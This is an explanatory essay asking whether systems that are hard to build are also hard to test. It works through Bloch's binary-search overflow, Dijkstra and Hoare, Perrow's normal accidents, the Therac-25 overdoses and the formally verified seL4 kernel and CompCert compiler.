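# Are systems that are hard to build also hard to test?

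## What it means for a system to be hard to build or hard to test

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Engineers use it to find mistakes before a system goes into use, but some usually get through. How many get through depends on how many mistakes the builders made and how many of those the testers missed. People often assume that these two numbers rise together, because the complexity that leads builders to make mistakes should also lead testers to miss them. If so, a clean test result is least informative for the systems where people most want one. In artificial intelligence, some similarly argue that a system that is hard to align, i.e. hard to train to pursue what its developers intend, would also be hard to recognise as misaligned.

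### One small program

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats this on the remaining half, so searching a billion items takes about thirty steps. It stores the ends of the remaining section as `low` and `high`, and calculates the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) described how that line caused a bug in the version he had written for Java's standard library.

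An ordinary Java integer can be no larger than 2,147,483,647, and a sum beyond that limit wraps round to a negative number. If the list has 1.5 billion items and the value is near the end, the first midpoint is 749,999,999, so the program moves `low` up to 750,000,000 while `high` stays at 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, exceeds the limit and is stored as −2,044,967,297. The program halves this number and crashes when it looks for an item at the resulting negative position. Every search for a value in the upper half of this list crashes in the same way, but no search of a list of a thousand items can. Writing the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2` fixes the problem because no intermediate result is larger than `high`.

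The line is a *fault*, a mistake in a system's design, code or requirements, also called a "bug" or "defect". The crash is a *failure*, which happens when something triggers a fault and the running system does the wrong thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a stage between the two, a wrong internal state that may or may not show on the outside. Here that state is the negative midpoint. A fault that has not yet caused a visible failure is a *latent fault*. Bloch's fault was latent for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

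To call the crash wrong, one needs a *specification*, a statement of what the system should do that is precise enough to judge it by. A specification for binary search might require it to return the position of the value, or report that the value is absent. This leaves open which position to return when the value occurs more than once. Avižienis and colleagues therefore recognise that a system can fail either by departing from its specification or by following one that describes the system's purpose badly.

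The tester also needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether an output is right, such as a specification, an older system or a human judge. Groce (2024), in *(Programs), Proofs and Refutations (and Tests and Mutants)*, imagines students arguing over a binary search on a whiteboard. One proposes checking it against linear search, which goes through the list from the start and which hardly anybody could get wrong. Another replies that if the list has duplicates, the two programs may return different positions that are both correct. The tester can accept any position that holds the value, but then linear search is useful only for checking "absent" answers, and a tester who makes up the lists already knows which values are absent.

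Whether a fault causes trouble depends on the *operational profile*, the range and frequency of inputs a system receives in real use. The midpoint line also appears in *Programming Pearls*, a 1986 textbook by Jon Bentley. The line did not change over the next twenty years, but Bloch writes that lists of a billion items, inconceivable when the book came out, were common at Google by 2006.

### What Dijkstra claimed

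Bentley took more care than most programmers do, proving his program correct and then testing it, but it still had a fault. The best-known statement that passing tests cannot rule out faults comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He made it at a NATO Science Committee conference on software engineering held near Rome in October 1969, and Buxton and Randell (1970) edited the conference record, *Software Engineering Techniques*. After Alan Perlis claimed that much of the complexity of programs is spurious and that a number of well-studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem, Dijkstra answered, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." His working paper for the conference has a longer version, which grants that tests can reveal bugs and ends "but never to show their absence".

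Dijkstra (1970) gives the same sentence as the corollary of an argument in *Notes on Structured Programming*. The notes are dated August 1969, two months before Rome, but the second edition is from April 1970, so the dates alone do not show which text had the sentence first. In *Question on Dijkstra Quote*, a reply to a mailing-list query, Paulson (1995) located the sentence on page 6 of the 1972 book *Structured Programming*. He also recalled that Dijkstra came to dislike the word "bugs" because it makes mistakes sound small.

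The argument starts from a computer at Dijkstra's university in Eindhoven, whose circuits could multiply two 27-bit integers. Each factor has 2^27 possible values, so testing the multiplier exhaustively means trying 2^54 pairs, about 1.8 × 10^16. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At twenty microseconds each, trying every pair would take 3.6 × 10^11 seconds, or roughly 11,400 years, which agrees with Dijkstra's "more than 10 000 years". *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, a lecture he gave after the Rome conference, puts the figure above 30,000 years, which corresponds to about sixty microseconds per multiplication. Today, a processor that tries a billion pairs a second would finish in about seven months, but it would need some 10^22 years to try all 2^128 pairs of 64-bit factors.

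A multiplier performs only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that the rest matter too because nobody knows beforehand which ones will come up. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" doesn't know the values, so they must be able to rely on the result for any pair. A tester can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical pairs of inputs.

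The slogan leaves out a condition of Dijkstra's argument, which is that the tester treats the mechanism as a *black box*, seeing its inputs and outputs but ignoring how it works inside. He concluded that people should look inside, and should build programs whose structure lets them reason from a few cases to all the rest. In the lecture he saw no reason why, for software, this might not eventually reduce the number of necessary test cases to zero.

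Showing that a program is wrong takes much less work than showing that it is right. In a binary search quiz in Communications of the ACM, readers needed only one failing input to reject each faulty version, but they had to find an argument that version six was correct.

### Where tests can show absence

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes the main exceptions. If a function has only a few possible inputs, a tester can try them all, and passing every test proves the function correct. Testing every input in a limited range is nearly as good if the range covers everything users care about. If a date function gives the right answer for every day within 10,000 years of today, about seven million cases, ordinary users will not encounter a fault, though an attacker could still give it a date outside the range.

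Tests can also complete a proof. A programmer can divide the inputs into classes, prove that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for every member, and then test one member of each class. Tony Hoare had made a similar proposal in Rome, just before Perlis and Dijkstra spoke, in which tests establish the base cases and an inductive argument extends the result to all other data.

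Binary search shows how much testing depends on the argument that untested inputs will behave like tested ones. One of the students in Groce's dialogue notices that very small lists make good tests. For example, if the loop runs while `low < high` when it should run while `low <= high`, every search of a one-item list for a value that is present fails. A tester might therefore try every arrangement of up to five items and argue that longer lists behave in the same way. That holds until the list is long enough for `low + high` to overflow. Bentley's proof missed the same problem. He described the midpoint line as setting a variable to the average of the two ends, which is true for mathematical integers but can be false for 32-bit integers. A proof shows that a program conforms to a specification under certain assumptions, and here the machine did not meet one of them. Bloch concluded that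 a proof is not enough without tests, and that even the two together leave some doubt.

### Hard to build, hard to test

*Construction difficulty* is how likely competent builders are to leave faults in a system, given ordinary effort. It can be high even for a very short program. Bloch recalls that when Bentley asked him and other new doctoral students to write a binary search, most of their programs were broken. Difficulty also grows with size. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is right with probability p, the whole is right with a probability of something like p^N. For 100 components with p = 0.99, that is about 37%, assuming mistakes in different components are independent.

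*Detectability* is the chance that a given programme of testing reveals a fault that is present. It depends on the method as much as on the fault. A test on a one-item list reveals the `<` mistake at once, but no test on lists of ordinary length can reveal the overflow. Yet Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, gave the midpoint formula to an automatic solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical condition. The solver found a pair of numbers that makes the formula overflow, both 2,147,483,647. This pair could not occur in a real search, because no Java list has an item at that position, but it is enough to point a programmer to the faulty line.

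All four combinations of the two properties occur.

| | Easier to test | Harder to test |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to build** | A function that turns the numbers 1 to 12 into the names of the months; twelve tests cover it | The 27-bit multiplier, tested as a black box |
| **Harder to build** | An optimising compiler, where a simple compiler exists to compare it with | OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system of the 1960s |

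How to classify the multiplier is a judgement, though Dijkstra counted it among the simplest mechanisms. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler also rearranges them for speed, which is intricate work. But a tester can put the same programs through a slow, plain compiler and check whether the translated programs behave differently. Groce calls this method, differential testing, one of the most useful ways to work around the lack of an oracle. It does not catch a misunderstanding built into both compilers.

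Hopkins told the Rome conference that OS/360 had about 1,000 errors in each release, and Schorr corrected him, saying that the number seemed to be slowly rising. Hopkins was unsure what the figure measured, because users reported fewer errors at some points in the release cycle than at others. Even taken at face value, the figure is ambiguous, because the errors users report are faults that the builders made and the testers missed. A large count could come from very many faults and decent testing, or from fewer faults and poor testing.

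One system can also belong in more than one cell, so it makes better sense to ask about kinds of fault than about whole systems. At Rome, Peter Lucas described a fault in the way an IBM compiler for the language PL/I allocated storage. According to Buxton and Randell's record, neither the compiler's writers nor product testing had found the fault, and Lucas thought random tests would not easily have found it. An attempt at a proof revealed it. When someone asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, Lucas said that nobody knew, and John Reynolds added that they become more likely to appear with time and wider use.

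### The rate of escaped faults

Take any one kind of fault. Let d be the chance that the builders make it, and m the chance that the tests miss it once it is there, so that m is one minus its detectability. The chance that the fault is both made and missed is d·m. An *escaped fault* is one to which both things have happened, and the rate of escaped faults is the average of d·m over all kinds of fault:

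E[d·m] = E[d]·E[m] + Cov(d, m)

E is the average, and Cov, the covariance, is the average of (d − E[d])·(m − E[m]). The covariance is positive when the faults builders are most likely to make tend to be the ones tests are most likely to miss, and negative when they tend to be the ones tests are most likely to catch. *Coupling* means that the covariance is positive.

The following numbers are illustrative. In every row, the builders have an average 0.2 chance of making a fault, and the tests have an average 0.2 chance of missing it.

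| How d and m go together | Calculation | Rate of escaped faults |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
| High d with high m | half the kinds 0.05 × 0.05, half 0.35 × 0.35 | 6.25% |
| High d with low m | half the kinds 0.35 × 0.05, half 0.05 × 0.35 | 1.75% |

The covariance of d and m is +0.0225 in the middle row and −0.0225 in the last. Out of a hundred kinds of fault, one would expect four to escape if d and m were independent, about six in the middle row, and fewer than two in the last. A manager who knew only the averages of d and m could not tell which of these to expect, even though the highest rate is more than three times the lowest.

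The covariance can be nonzero only if both quantities vary. If every kind of fault were equally likely to be made, it would be zero even if the tests caught some kinds more often than others. Software reliability researchers use a related quantity, the difficulty function, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen program written to a given specification fails on a given input.

People who disagree about whether hard-to-build systems are hard to test mostly disagree about the covariance, the last term of the formula, or about the size of m. Some think complexity hides faults from both builders and testers, which would make the covariance positive. Others think checking a system is easier than making it, so m stays low even for the kinds of fault where d is high. Still others think mistakes in difficult work tend to cause failures that nobody can overlook, which would make the covariance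 negative.

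## The view that complexity hides faults from builders and testers alike

Some people expect that systems that are harder to build also tend to be harder to test. They argue that designers who cannot keep a whole system in mind make mistakes in the parts they lose track of, and that testers with the same limits do not think to look there.

### Designs with no obvious deficiencies

In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) distinguished two ways of designing software. One is to make the design so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, and the other is to make it so complicated that it has no obvious ones.

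He drew this from two failures of the mid-1960s. At the computer manufacturer Elliott Brothers, he was responsible for the operating software for the company's 503 machine. Nobody had planned how the programs would share the main storage, or worked out that Elliott's own software would already fill it. Hoare discovered this only after two delivery dates had passed, when he stopped believing the schedules and looked into the project himself. The programmers then finished a compiler on time, but it translated two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the existing one. Elliott abandoned the project after more than thirty man-years of work. A senior manager told Hoare that he had let his programmers do things he did not himself understand. At the time Hoare thought nobody could understand the whole of such a system, but he later decided the manager was right.

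This story supports only half of the view. Complexity hid the storage problem from the builders for months, but no tester could have missed a compiler that ran five hundred times too slowly.

Hoare's other example, the design of a successor to the programming language ALGOL 60, fits this view better. In October 1965, the international group responsible for it set aside a draft that he admired in favour of a more ambitious one. He recalled that a year later the experts in the group could not see the new design's defects. The language existed only on paper and could not be run, so their review was the only test. The group submitted the design for approval in 1968, then spent six more years revising its description. Hoare was on the losing side of the dispute, so his account of what the experts missed is not neutral.

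In discussing PL/I, IBM's even larger language, he argued that nobody can write a wholly reliable program if the correctness of each part depends on checking that every other part has avoided all the traps in the language. Builders have to do this checking as they write, and testers have to do it again afterwards, so every extra dependency adds work for both.

Hoare also said that the simple way of designing is "far more difficult", and compared the insight it needs to that needed to discover physical laws. So the effort that goes into a system is a poor guide to how hard it will be to test. Someone who works hard to simplify a design will leave fewer faults in it and make the remaining ones easier to see. Hoare feared the complexity that remains when nobody does this work.

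Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that some of the complexity of software cannot be removed. He divided the making of software into accidental tasks, such as expressing a design in a programming language, and essential tasks of shaping the complex concepts behind the program. He thought most of the big past gains in productivity had come from removing artificial obstacles to the accidental tasks. *No Silver Bullet* (2016), a commentary on the essay, quotes his belief that the hard part is specifying, designing and testing the concepts, not writing them down and testing whether the code is faithful to them. On Brooks's view, better tools make it easier to check that a program matches its design, but checking that the design is right stays hard for the same reason that creating it was hard.

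Size makes this worse. In *No silver bullet*, Chidera (2022) summarises the essay as saying that a larger program has more different elements, which in most cases interact in nonlinear ways. Dijkstra's p^N counted only the mistakes inside components, but a system of 100 components also has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that could interact. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the groups of three by about eight. Most of these pairs and groups never interact, but neither the builder nor the tester can be sure which do.

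### Small failures that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar argument about industrial plants after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He was interested in two properties, which *When accidents are normal* quotes him defining. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of production, whether or not anyone designed them to. *Tight coupling* means that there is no slack between two things, so that whatever happens in one directly affects the other. (This is a separate idea from the statistical coupling of d and m.)

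In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins retells an example from Perrow's book in which trouble that began with an airliner's coffee maker meant the crew had to land without flaps, reverse thrust or a working antiskid system. They braked hard, the brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

An aircraft's coffee maker is a simple device, and the people who check it ask whether it heats water safely. The people who check the flaps ask whether they extend. Nobody asks whether the coffee maker can disable the flaps, because the design shows no connection between them. Testers usually work from the same description of the design, so they also test the two separately. Anyone who suspected a hidden connection would have thousands of pairs of parts to test, and some accidents require three or four small failures at once. When such a combination occurs in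 service, tight coupling lets the trouble spread before the operators can work out what is happening.

Perrow's book is about accidents in operation, but extending it to testing follows closely from his definitions. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, he distinguished *system accidents* from accidents caused by a component's failure by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction. Almost by definition, then, a system accident will get past any test plan that lists only what the designers anticipated. Tests that pick their inputs at random may catch it, because they do not depend on anyone having thought of the danger.

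Adding safeguards may not help either. Perrow argues that precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident, according to Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Normal Accidents*. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

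Research on *high-reliability organisations* challenges this pessimism. Researchers studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, firefighting teams and electricity grid management, and reported that they ran dangerous operations with very few accidents. They credited agreement on the importance of safety, freedom for junior staff to act in a crisis, systematic learning from near misses, and backup staff and equipment. For example, the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing.

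Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, replied that the systems in these studies are neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that barely interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft. They themselves described staff who had nearly full technical knowledge of their operations. By contrast, the Space Shuttle had some 4,000 critical components, and NASA flew it with more than 3,000 waivers for problems in them that it had not completely resolved.

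I find this reply convincing within its limits. Perrow had already accepted that better organisation and technology seemed to have made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

But if analysts reclassify a system as loosely coupled because it has a good safety record, no safe system can count as evidence against Perrow's theory.

Dulac and colleagues remark that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, so the two properties are not independent. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, which applies Perrow's theory to aviation, notes that the interface between two parts can also count as a part. Under his categories, one analyst could therefore attribute an accident to an unforeseen interaction and another could attribute it to a component failure.

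Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was wrong to conclude that accidents in such systems are inevitable, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (duplicating parts). Designers can instead remove a hazard or simplify the system. If two connectors have different shapes, nobody can plug them together wrongly, so nobody needs to test for that mistake. Lifeboats save passengers whatever made the ship sink. Measures like these make hidden faults matter less, though they don't make them easier to find.

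### Faults behind layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason took part in the same debates. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traces how Reason developed this idea over about ten years, while the ideas of Perrow and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen were circulating.

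Reason gave two causes for the holes. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. *Latent conditions* come from the system's design or management. RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model* gives understaffing and inadequate equipment as examples. A latent fault in a program is one kind of latent condition, but the term is much broader. Because the holes move, a test of the defences shows only their state on that day.

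Rasmussen added that when defences overlap, a breach in one has no immediate visible effect, so people may not notice it until the others fail too. Suppose a machine has three independent safeguards, each of which stops 99 out of 100 dangerous events. One event in a million gets past all three. If a fault makes one safeguard useless, one event in 10,000 gets through. A tester who sets off 100 dangerous events and watches only for accidents has about a 1% chance of seeing one, while a tester who tries the broken safeguard on its own will see it fail at the first attempt. Layers therefore hide faults from people who look only at the final outcome, which is similar to Dijkstra's argument about testing a black box.

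Latent conditions in Reason's model need not stay hidden. RCEMLearning recommends reporting near misses to find them, and PSNet's *Human error* (2015) notes that Reason's article also sets out the principles of high-reliability organisations.

Dulac and colleagues object more fundamentally to models that treat an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers can break by making parts more reliable, duplicating them or putting barriers between them. They do not single out Reason, but his slices are barriers of this kind. They argue that adding a barrier only produces a new chain that includes the barrier's failure. Such models also miss accidents in which no part fails. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, they generated spurious signals. The software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a landing, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft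 crashed. The legs and the software both worked as designed, and both would have passed separate tests.

The authors conclude that safety is a property of a whole system. Examining one valve can show whether the valve is reliable, but not whether the plant is safe. They propose analysing how the technical and social parts of a system control one another, as Rasmussen did for the Zeebrugge ferry accident. The people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable did not know how their choices affected everyone else's. This criticism changes the explanation of why faults escape, but it is no more reassuring to testers than Perrow's account, because the dangerous interactions still go unchecked.

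### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' papers but could not get details of how AECL developed the software.

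The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about a hundred times stronger hit a metal target and then passed through a filter that absorbed much of it. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in place for each mode. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong position. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this, but on the Therac-25 AECL left most of the job to software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the assumption that extensive testing had reduced them. It still assigned a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the event "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying the number.

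A timing fault caused two of the accidents. After the operator entered a prescription, the program set the strength of the beam and then adjusted some magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout that time, but it stopped checking after the first of several short delays and missed any later change. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did read the new entry and moved the turntable to match. If an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, the screen would show electron mode and the turntable would move to the electron position, but the beam would stay at X-ray strength. The software never checked that the turntable position matched the beam strength.

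An operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, did this on 21 March 1986. She had learned to type quickly, and X-rays were the more common treatment, so the slip was easy to make. The machine stopped and showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had ordered, because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after a pause, and the machine fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads and, according to later simulations, received between 16,500 and 25,000. The patient died five months later.

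Two AECL engineers spent the next day running tests and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received a fatal overdose. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then repeated the procedure with her until the message reappeared, and found that it depended on typing speed. He had to practise before he could reproduce it at will, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. An engineer who entered the data slowly and carefully was therefore unlikely to find the fault, while an operator became more likely to trigger it as she gained experience. The machine had treated more than 500 patients at Tyler before the first accident there.

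The same fault was in the software of the older Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription were setting off the fault. The hardware circuits stopped the beam each time, so the fault was only a nuisance.

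This is Rasmussen's point in practice. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients but also kept anyone from recognising the fault, and AECL reused Therac-20 routines in a machine that lacked the interlocks. Yet beginners had been triggering the fault regularly for as long as the centre had owned the Therac-20, and recording every blown fuse and investigating the cause could have led AECL to it. Beginners were far more likely than other users to expose the fault, but nobody treated their use of the machine as a test.

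A different fault caused the accident at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Leveson and Turner explain that the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times before each treatment and added one to a counter on every pass. If the counter was not zero, another routine checked the position of the turntable. The counter was a single byte, which holds at most 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" on one of those passes, while the turntable was in a position used only for lining up the patient, and the full beam came on.

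If operators press the button at random moments, the chance of this is 1 in 256 each time. A tester would need about 177 attempts for an even chance of seeing the failure, and about 770 to be 95% sure of seeing it. The machine worked perfectly in tests by AECL's engineers, who found the flaw only when they examined the software after a week of checking the hardware. The flaw is the same sort of mistake as the overflow in Bloch's binary search. A tester who ran the set-up routine 256 times on its own and watched the counter would have found it at once.

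In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, Leveson called the design unnecessarily complex and in one sense untestable, since standard techniques would most likely have missed the known errors. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a very narrow window of time. He pointed out that factories and hospitals had run these machines for thousands of hours without accident.

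However, AECL's testing was also poor. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Engineers had done little testing of the software alone, and the company admitted that it had no single test plan. The case therefore cannot show how many faults good testing would have missed in a program this complex.

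Both known faults also led to the same condition, a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong place. Thousands of sequences of events might cause it, too many to test, but an independent device could check for the condition itself. The FDA eventually required a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL added a circuit to cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, which makes them much less independent.

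### Prediction or hindsight

Perrow's book came out before the Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and Exxon Valdez disasters. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) says these events bore out his warnings perfectly, but adds that investigators now look for unexpected interactions and often find them. Almost any large accident involves several things going wrong together, so investigators who expect to find an interaction usually will.

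Accidents are also a biased source of evidence about testing. Investigators study faults that somebody made and every test missed, so the tests failed in every case they examine, whatever the covariance of d and m. The Therac-25 case shows in detail how complexity can hide a fault from both builders and testers. It cannot show that this happens more often in complex systems than in simple ones, because the faults that AECL's testers caught before the machine went on sale left no comparable record.

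Some versions of the view are hard to test even in principle. Perrow used "normal" to mean that accidents are inherent in a system, and said that they might be rare, so a long period without one does not refute him. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) attributes a stronger claim to him, that in complex and tightly coupled systems a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever people do to prevent it. Researchers could check this if they classified systems before looking at their safety records. The dispute over aircraft carriers shows how much the result would depend on who classified the systems.

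Hoare's version predicts, more modestly, that simplifying a system will reduce its faults and make the remaining ones easier to find. He tried something like this at Elliott. After the 503 project collapsed, he accepted no request that would take more than three months to deliver and allowed nothing he did not understand. His teams began to deliver software on the promised dates, and within a year the company had recovered. But this was one company, it had also made its teams smaller and its projects less ambitious, and Hoare reported whether the software arrived on time but not how many faults it contained.

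The view fits errors in the requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought to include, better than it fits coding errors. A tester who works from the same requirements will not think of the missing condition either, but can check the code against those requirements. Leveson and Turner described the Therac-25 as unusual because most computer-related accidents had come from requirements errors, not coding errors. To measure the covariance, researchers would need to count the faults that tests caught as well as those that escaped, in systems whose complexity they had measured beforehand.

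## The view that checking a system is easier than making it

Perrow and Hoare pictured a tester with the same limits as the builder. Others observe that people can often recognise a right answer they could not have found. If this holds for engineered systems, then even if builders make many mistakes in difficult work, testers will still catch most of them (a low m in the formula for escaped faults).

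### Answers that are easy to check

To find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051, a person with no shortcut can divide it by each prime in turn until the twenty-third, 83, goes into it exactly 97 times. Checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes only one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow, because every two extra digits multiply the possible divisors by about ten but make the multiplication only slightly longer. There are better methods than trying every divisor, but no published method could factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on today's computers within a lifetime. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

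Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, puts such questions in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence, called a *certificate*, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, 83 is a certificate for the question "does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Even if someone did, factoring might still turn out to be in P.

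The definition covers only the answer that a solution exists. A finished Sudoku grid shows that the puzzle has a solution, and anyone can check its rows, columns and boxes in a minute or two. Someone who claims that a puzzle has no solution may have no proof that short.

Software has the same asymmetry. Testing is a search for a certificate that a program has a bug, such as the very long list that crashed Bloch's binary search. If the program has no bugs, there may be no short certificate to show it.

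### A program that halts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw too much from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Because NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check, it cannot show that checking is easy in general. As a counterexample, he noted that anyone can write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and exits. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly check, for every program, whether it halts.

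Several commenters replied that in practice a checker has to judge only the program they are given. A program with no loops or recursion plainly halts. Given a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one, the checker may be unable to tell whether it halts, but can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Another commenter thought the maker should have to supply a proof with the program. The checker's job is then easy almost by definition, because they reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

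One commenter suggested a better counterexample, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Making 8,051 from 83 and 97 takes one multiplication, but a checker who receives only 8,051 has to factor it. The maker loses this advantage by handing over the two primes. So whether checking is harder than making depends largely on whether the maker must supply evidence with the product and whether the checker can refuse a product without it. The hospitals that bought the Therac-25 received a figure for its hours of use, which was not evidence about the timing fault.

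### Software that comes with a proof

Formal verification can supply such evidence for software. People write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a tool called a proof assistant checks every step. The proof then serves as a certificate that the program behaves correctly on every input, which tests can seldom establish.

The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. The team first wrote an abstract specification, which describes what each request to the kernel should do but not how. They also built a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which a tool translated into a second, more detailed specification. Then they wrote the C code by hand. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the detailed specification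 allows only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. So the C code does only what the abstract specification allows, and if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop.

Most of the work in the first of these two steps went into *invariants*, statements that must be true before and after every request. One is that every reference to a running program points to a real program. The team proved more than 150 invariants. Many depend on one another, so a change that breaks one can invalidate the proofs of others.

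| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and code, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| Proof of seL4 itself | 11 |
| General tools and libraries for the proof | 9 |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years and that repeating it would take fewer than ten. It counts 160 bugs in the C code. Tests and student projects that ran the kernel found 16 before the proof of the C code had started in earnest, and the proof found the other 144.

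On these figures the tests missed nine faults out of ten. The comparison is unfair to testing, because the team did not try to find every fault that way, and a determined tester would surely have found more. Most of the faults in the C code were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or changes that a programmer had not carried through. For example, one chip reports the value 255 when no interrupt (a signal from a device) is waiting. The code checked for 255 almost everywhere, but in one place it checked for zero. None of the faults in the C code came from a flawed algorithm, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

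The team had found the deeper mistakes earlier, when it proved that the two specifications agreed. That step led to about 500 changes to the specifications, roughly half of which corrected faults in the design or the algorithms. So the proof exposed both the subtle faults that, on the first view, people are likely to miss, and many simple ones that the tests had not triggered.

Proof also made the kernel more work to change. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke properties on which earlier proofs relied, and repairing those proofs took about a person-year. The team also rearranged parts of the code solely to make the proof easier.

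A system designed for checking can therefore take more effort to make and less to check, which fits Hoare's remark that the simple way of designing is the more difficult one. The seL4 team estimated that a second verified kernel would take eight person-years, about twice the standard estimate for an ordinary kernel of that size. An outsider can then run the proof assistant again and concentrate on the specification and the assumptions instead of hunting for faults in the C code. Almost all of the extra effort went into the evidence. The code itself took less time than the roughly six person-years spent on an earlier kernel of the same family, and the team credited the Haskell prototype with saving money.

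The proof did not cover the compiler, and a faulty compiler can turn correct C code into wrong machine instructions. CompCert is a C compiler with its own proof that the instructions it produces do what the C code says. The seL4 developers quote the findings of researchers who tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a differential testing tool that generates random C programs. The researchers found bugs in the optimising stage of every other compiler they tested, but none in that stage of CompCert. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of trying, they could not make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code. The bugs they had found in earlier versions were in parts that CompCert's proof did not cover.

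This is better evidence than the count of bugs in seL4, because the same testers used the same method on verified and unverified programs that do the same job. But CompCert has an advantage besides its proof, because it attempts fewer optimisations than its main rivals and so has fewer chances to get one wrong.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. The systems had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found faults, some serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. The faults were in parts that the proofs assumed to be correct. Most were where verified code meets unverified code, for example where it calls the operating system or reads from the network, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers found no faults in the proved parts of the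 protocols.

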